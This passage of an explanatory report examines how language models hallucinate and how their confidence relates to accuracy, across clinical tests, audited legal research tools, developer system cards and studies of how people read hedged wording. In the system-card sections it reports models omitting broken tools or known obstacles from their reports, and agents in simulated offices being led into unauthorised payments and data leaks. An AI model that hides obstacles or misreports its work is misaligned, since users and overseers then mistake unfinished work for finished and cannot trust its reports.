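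If the filter misses a detail that the model invented, that detail can become part of the context for the diagnosis, much like the false details that Omar's group planted in their cases. But a warning about the supplied information may not help here, because the model itself was the source. The counts measure errors and how far they reach into the diagnosis. They omit genuine patient statements that the filter blocked by mistake, which would be equivalent to a prompt suppressing correct content.

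### Confidence and possible harm

These clinical tests give little evidence on whether a model's confidence falls when a record is wrong, though the experiments on misleading passages in general questions suggest that it often doesn't. Mount Sinai's description of the answers as "confident" refers to their tone. *Med-HEAL* reports "calibrated" accuracy, which is accuracy corrected for the grader's mistakes and doesn't involve a confidence score.

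Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 sometimes estimated the likelihood of a disease better than clinicians did, although both were far from the true rates. A model's probabilities can therefore be more accurate than clinicians' and still be poorly calibrated.

Agreement between repeated answers is an indirect clue to their reliability. In the test of unsafe instructions, Nordqvist reports that in 80.4% of the groups of ten identical runs, every response fell into the same category. Sampling agreement would have given all of those responses full confidence, including any that were harmful on all ten runs. Some of the other groups included both safe and harmful choices, and a low agreement score could have alerted a clinician to these.

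Error rates are also an imperfect guide to harm. Kim and colleagues surveyed medical professionals and researchers, 59 of whom rated the impact of the hallucinations they had encountered. Seven called it high or very high, and 31 called it low or absent. Many had ways of dealing with hallucinations, most often checking other sources.

In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) audited five models for this problem using 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist. Any substantive elaboration on those 45 was therefore unsupported, as in the test by Omar's group. They then sorted the errors into clinical, operational and epistemic tiers, reasoning that a clinician would act differently on an invented treatment protocol than on an invented citation.

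The distinction could change which of two prompts is better. Suppose one prompt leaves ten errors in 100 answers, all invented citations, and another leaves six, four of them invented protocols. The second has the lower hallucination rate, but the first would probably be safer for a clinic. A set like this could also be used to measure how often a warning makes a model reject something real, because the other 55 questions name nothing invented.

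## Legal products, deployed models and the people who use them

Companies sell lawyers research tools that search legal sources before answering. In most of the experiments so far, a researcher chose the misleading text. These tools retrieve their own context, so their errors are closer to the ones users encounter.

### Legal research tools that cite real cases

These tools use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a database for documents that seem relevant to the question and puts them in the prompt, and a language model then writes an answer with citations. Vendors made strong claims for this method. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

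Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two products from Thomson Reuters. One of those, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, searches cases and statutes. The other, Ask Practical Law AI, searches only guidance written by the company's own lawyers. The test had 202 questions:

- 80 on general legal research, some of them from bar exam preparation
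- 70 on the law of a particular place or time
- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 with a false premise

Magesh and colleagues registered the questions before the test, so they couldn't pick questions the tools had failed. Between March and May 2024 they put each question to each tool in a new conversation, and they graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no sources for its main claims. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and leaves out the incomplete answers.

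| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, complete answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Across all the questions, Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but only because it gave few complete answers. Nearly half of its complete answers were wrong or wrongly sourced.

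With 202 questions, each hallucination rate has a margin of error of five or six points, so Westlaw's was clearly higher than the other two. Part of the difference may come from length, since Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and a longer answer has more room for a mistake. At the same risk of error per word, 350-word answers from Lexis+ AI would contain a hallucination about 26% of the time. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap, though a lawyer still has to check every claim in the longer answer.

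GPT-4, which answered without searching documents, hallucinated more often than any of the three legal products. But its prompt included the instruction "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary", which Magesh and colleagues added to get firm claims and citations comparable with those of the products. Since instructions can change how often a model abstains, the comparison may overstate how much document search helped.

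### What the cited sources really said

Many of the errors cited a real source. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral has got back part of the loan money, but the Court had held the opposite. Lexis+ AI cited *Byrd v. State* for a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land, a case in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down. Ask Practical Law AI wrote that the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases and cited three articles, all of which discuss the end of that standard.

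The third error is plainly a context-dependent hallucination, since the documents the tool cited contained the right answer. Checking that the source exists would catch none of the three errors. When asked for notable opinions by an invented judge, Lexis+ AI offered a real case that another judge had decided, so LexisNexis's promise about linked citations could still hold in the narrow sense that the cited case exists.

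The tools showed which documents they had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could judge what had contributed to each hallucination. They found poor retrieval in 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, and faulty reasoning in 28% and 61%. (A hallucination could have several causes.) Because Westlaw hallucinated twice as often, the two searches failed at similar rates across all questions, with poor retrieval contributing to a hallucination on about 8% of questions for Lexis+ AI and 7% for Westlaw. Faulty reasoning contributed on about 5% and 20%, and this was the main difference between the tools. Magesh and colleagues could not see which passages the software had passed to the model, so some apparent reasoning errors may have been caused by missing text.

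Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software writes the answer first, then adds citations and leaves out cases that Westlaw has marked as bad law. If so, omitting the overruled case removes the one clue that would have warned the lawyer about the rule.

The legal tools handled false premises better than the clinical models handled invented details. Accuracy was highest on these questions, and both Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often corrected the mistake. The grading was more lenient here, because a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources counted as correct. The task was also easier in that the false premise was usually the main point of the question, whereas the invented disease or test was one detail among many in a patient's case.

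Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions to test the vendors' claims, so the rates don't estimate how often lawyers encounter errors in daily work. LexisNexis also released a second version of its tool soon after the test. The audit shows that many errors remain with retrieval, but it did not test whether confidence scores or alternative prompts would reduce them.

### What developers report about newer models

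Most experiments in earlier sections used small or older models, so developers' own reports on their current models are worth comparing. These reports, called system cards, are long documents about a model's tests and safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a hallucination test built from ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The new model answers the same prompts, and OpenAI counts how often a response contains any error and how often it repeats the error the user flagged. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, especially at settings that allow little time for reasoning.

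OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to errors, so the rates are far higher than in ordinary use. The selection may also favour the new model. Suppose an older model gets a question wrong on half of its runs, and users flag those runs. If the same model ran again, it would repeat the error only half the time, even though it had not improved. A fair comparison needs a test that was not drawn from either model's mistakes. If many of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the selection explains part of Astra's lead.

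Neither measure distinguishes giving better answers from giving fewer or shorter ones. OpenAI adjusts its health scores for length because long answers can meet more of the grading criteria, but it doesn't describe a similar adjustment for hallucinations.

Another of OpenAI's tests comes closer to measuring abstention. It gives the model a task that would normally require a web search, but with a broken search tool, and counts how often the final message doesn't mention the problem. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. That ratio could mean a fall from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%, and the first would matter far more to users.

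Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found the two GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. A reader could easily mistake unfinished work for finished work, even if every sentence in the report were true.

Anthropic tests separately for "factual" and "input" hallucinations, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Input hallucinations are presumably closer to the errors discussed here, and OpenAI's flagged conversations could contain both kinds. The summary also lists calibration as part of honesty, meaning that the model expresses appropriate uncertainty and doesn't guess when its confidence is low. A model could meet this standard of behaviour fairly well without its stated percentages matching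 its accuracy, so a good result on such a test can't be compared with an ECE or a Brier score.

Test conditions matter as much as the definitions. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes a note on OpenAI's announcement of the model: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". A customer who uses one effort setting for everything would get lower scores than the published ones on some tests. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran the evaluations.

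### How far the older results carry over

The GPT-6 Astra card also contains a rare test of one fixed instruction on several generations of model, though it concerns actions rather than false answers. The models worked in simulated offices, with email, web browsers and sales software, on tasks designed to lead them into mistakes such as unauthorised payments or leaks of private data. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a prompt policy that told the model when to stop and ask for the user's approval.

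| Model | Harmful outcomes, no policy | Harmful outcomes, with policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The instruction removed more than half of the harmful outcomes for each of the older models but only about an eighth for Astra. Astra also did better without the instruction than any of the older models did with it. Astra seems to have learned most of the instructed behaviour in training.

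Prompts against hallucination may likewise become less useful with newer models. The warning about invented clinical details helped the models of 2025, but it could help much less with a model trained to assess its sources critically, or it could make that model too cautious.

Other findings should carry over better. The mathematical results hold for any model, and leading models still follow misleading context. The effect of such context on their confidence is less certain, and the error and honesty figures that OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise don't measure that effect.

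### How people read a model's uncertainty

A confidence score helps only if it changes what somebody does with the answer. Most chatbot users never see a score, and they judge how far to trust an answer by its tone.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. The calibration gap is the difference between the two calibration errors, and the discrimination gap is the difference between the two AUROC scores. When people saw the models' ordinary explanations, their confidence was less well calibrated than the models' own confidence scores and distinguished correct from incorrect answers less well.

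In a second experiment, people judged answers with different types of explanation. Steyvers and colleagues then used a rule to select the type of explanation according to the model's confidence in each answer. With the selected explanations, both gaps narrowed for all three models tested, though people's calibration error generally remained higher than the model's. The evidence that the discrimination gap had changed was very strong for two of the models, with the data more than 100 times as likely if it had changed as if it had not. For the third model, the data were about 6.5 times as likely.

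This is good evidence that people respond to wording and that ordinary explanations leave out information the model has. However, the rule was applied to judgements already collected, so nobody used a system whose wording consistently followed its confidence. People might learn to rely on the wording of such a system, which would make the effect larger, or they might stop noticing hedges they see repeatedly.

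Closing the gap makes people's trust only as accurate as the model's own confidence. In the ten-answer example from the first section, the model gave five answers a confidence of 0.9, of which three were right, and five a confidence of 0.5, of which two were right. If people at first trust all ten answers at 0.9, their calibration error is 0.40, compared with the model's 0.20, and their AUROC is 0.50. If better wording leads them to adopt the model's scores exactly, their calibration error falls to 0.20 and their AUROC rises to 0.60. The gaps between people and the model in calibration error and AUROC are then zero, but people are still 90% confident in five answers, two of which are wrong. If a misleading document caused those two errors without lowering the model's confidence, wording that matched that confidence would pass the model's overconfidence on to readers.

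Matching words to numbers is also hard, because small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer that began with a given phrase.

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
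| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

More people relied on "I would answer it's" than on "I'm pretty sure it's", even though the first phrase doesn't express certainty. All of these rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements for each phrase. At that sample size, a rate near 68% has a standard error of about 9 points, so the order of neighbouring phrases could easily change in a larger sample. The difference between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

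The study also counted the hedges that chat models produce. The most common were "I'm not sure" (2,338 uses) and "I'm not entirely sure" (748). When phrases of this kind were followed by "maybe it's", almost nobody relied on the answer. That is appropriate for a wild guess, but if an answer has a 60% chance of being right, such a hedge could put people off it, while giving the answer without a hedge would attract too much trust.

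These rates can't be read as probabilities. If 68% of people rely on a phrase, they don't necessarily think the answer has a 68% chance of being right. Some may rely on anything above 50%, and others may want near certainty.

### From a calibrated score to a better decision

A lower calibration error improves a decision only if it moves an answer across the line between relying on it and checking it. Where that line lies depends on costs, as in the threshold rule for abstaining. If checking an answer costs C and relying on a wrong one costs L, relying is cheaper when the chance p that the answer is right satisfies

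p > 1 − C/L

Suppose a check on any of the same ten answers takes ten minutes and always finds the error. The user follows the rule exactly, first with the raw scores of 0.9 and 0.5 and then with the recalibrated scores of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Cost of an unnoticed error | Confidence needed | Total cost, raw scores | Total cost, recalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.33 | 75 minutes | 75 minutes |
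| 50 minutes | 0.80 | 150 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 500 minutes | 0.98 | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |

Recalibration lowers the ECE from 0.20 to 0 in every row, but it saves time only in the second. With either set of scores, the user relies on every answer when errors do little harm and checks every answer when they do serious harm, as in a court filing. Even in the second row, recalibration helps only by leading the user to check all ten answers.

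A legal tool could label every complete answer with the tool's average accuracy. Based on the 2024 audit, the label for Lexis+ AI would be "79% likely to be accurate". This would be fairer than "hallucination-free" and might lead some lawyers to check more, but it would not help them decide where to start.

Even when confidence scores differ between answers, using them to filter out errors can also remove many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* gives an example with a well-calibrated score and an error rate of 25%. To reduce the error rate to 5%, the system has to discard more than half of its correct answers, which leaves the user with fewer than 40 answers to 100 questions. The paper also cites an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of model and task, so this trade-off is typical of a fairly good method. A law firm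 might accept it if a person checked the discarded answers, but probably not if the tool simply refused to answer.

All of this assumes that people apply the rule. They may instead ignore the score, stop trusting the tool after one bad answer, or skip reading the source when the score is high. The medical professionals whom Kim and colleagues surveyed commonly checked other sources, and that habit could weaken as a result.

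### An experiment that would settle it

Evidence of better decisions has to come from an experiment in which people make decisions. Lawyers, for example, could work through realistic research questions with a tool whose answers are the same for everyone. The experimenters would assign them at random to see one of these:

- the answers alone
- the answers with raw confidence scores
- the answers with recalibrated scores
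- the answers in wording that matches the recalibrated scores
- the answers with recalibrated scores shuffled among them

The shuffled scores are the important control. If they reduce errors as much as the real scores do, the benefit comes from a general reminder to be careful, and a printed warning would work as well. Adding a group without the tool would show whether using it improves on ordinary research.

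Participants should be able to open the sources, though doing so should take time, and their payment should reflect how much harm a mistake would do. The main result would be the quality of the final work for the time spent. The experimenters should also count separately how often people accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones, because a method that makes people suspicious of everything improves the first figure and worsens the second. Some questions should come with an overruled case or a document that misstates the law, since the model's confidence is most likely to mislead people when it is given such material.

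Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. If people accept 40% of the wrong answers without scores and 30% with them, each group needs about 350 judgements of wrong answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, and more if each person makes several judgements. If the tool gets a fifth of its answers wrong, each group would have to judge nearly 1,800 answers in total. The experimenters could reduce that number by including a higher proportion of wrong answers, but participants would notice that the tool was unreliable and trust it less than they would at work.
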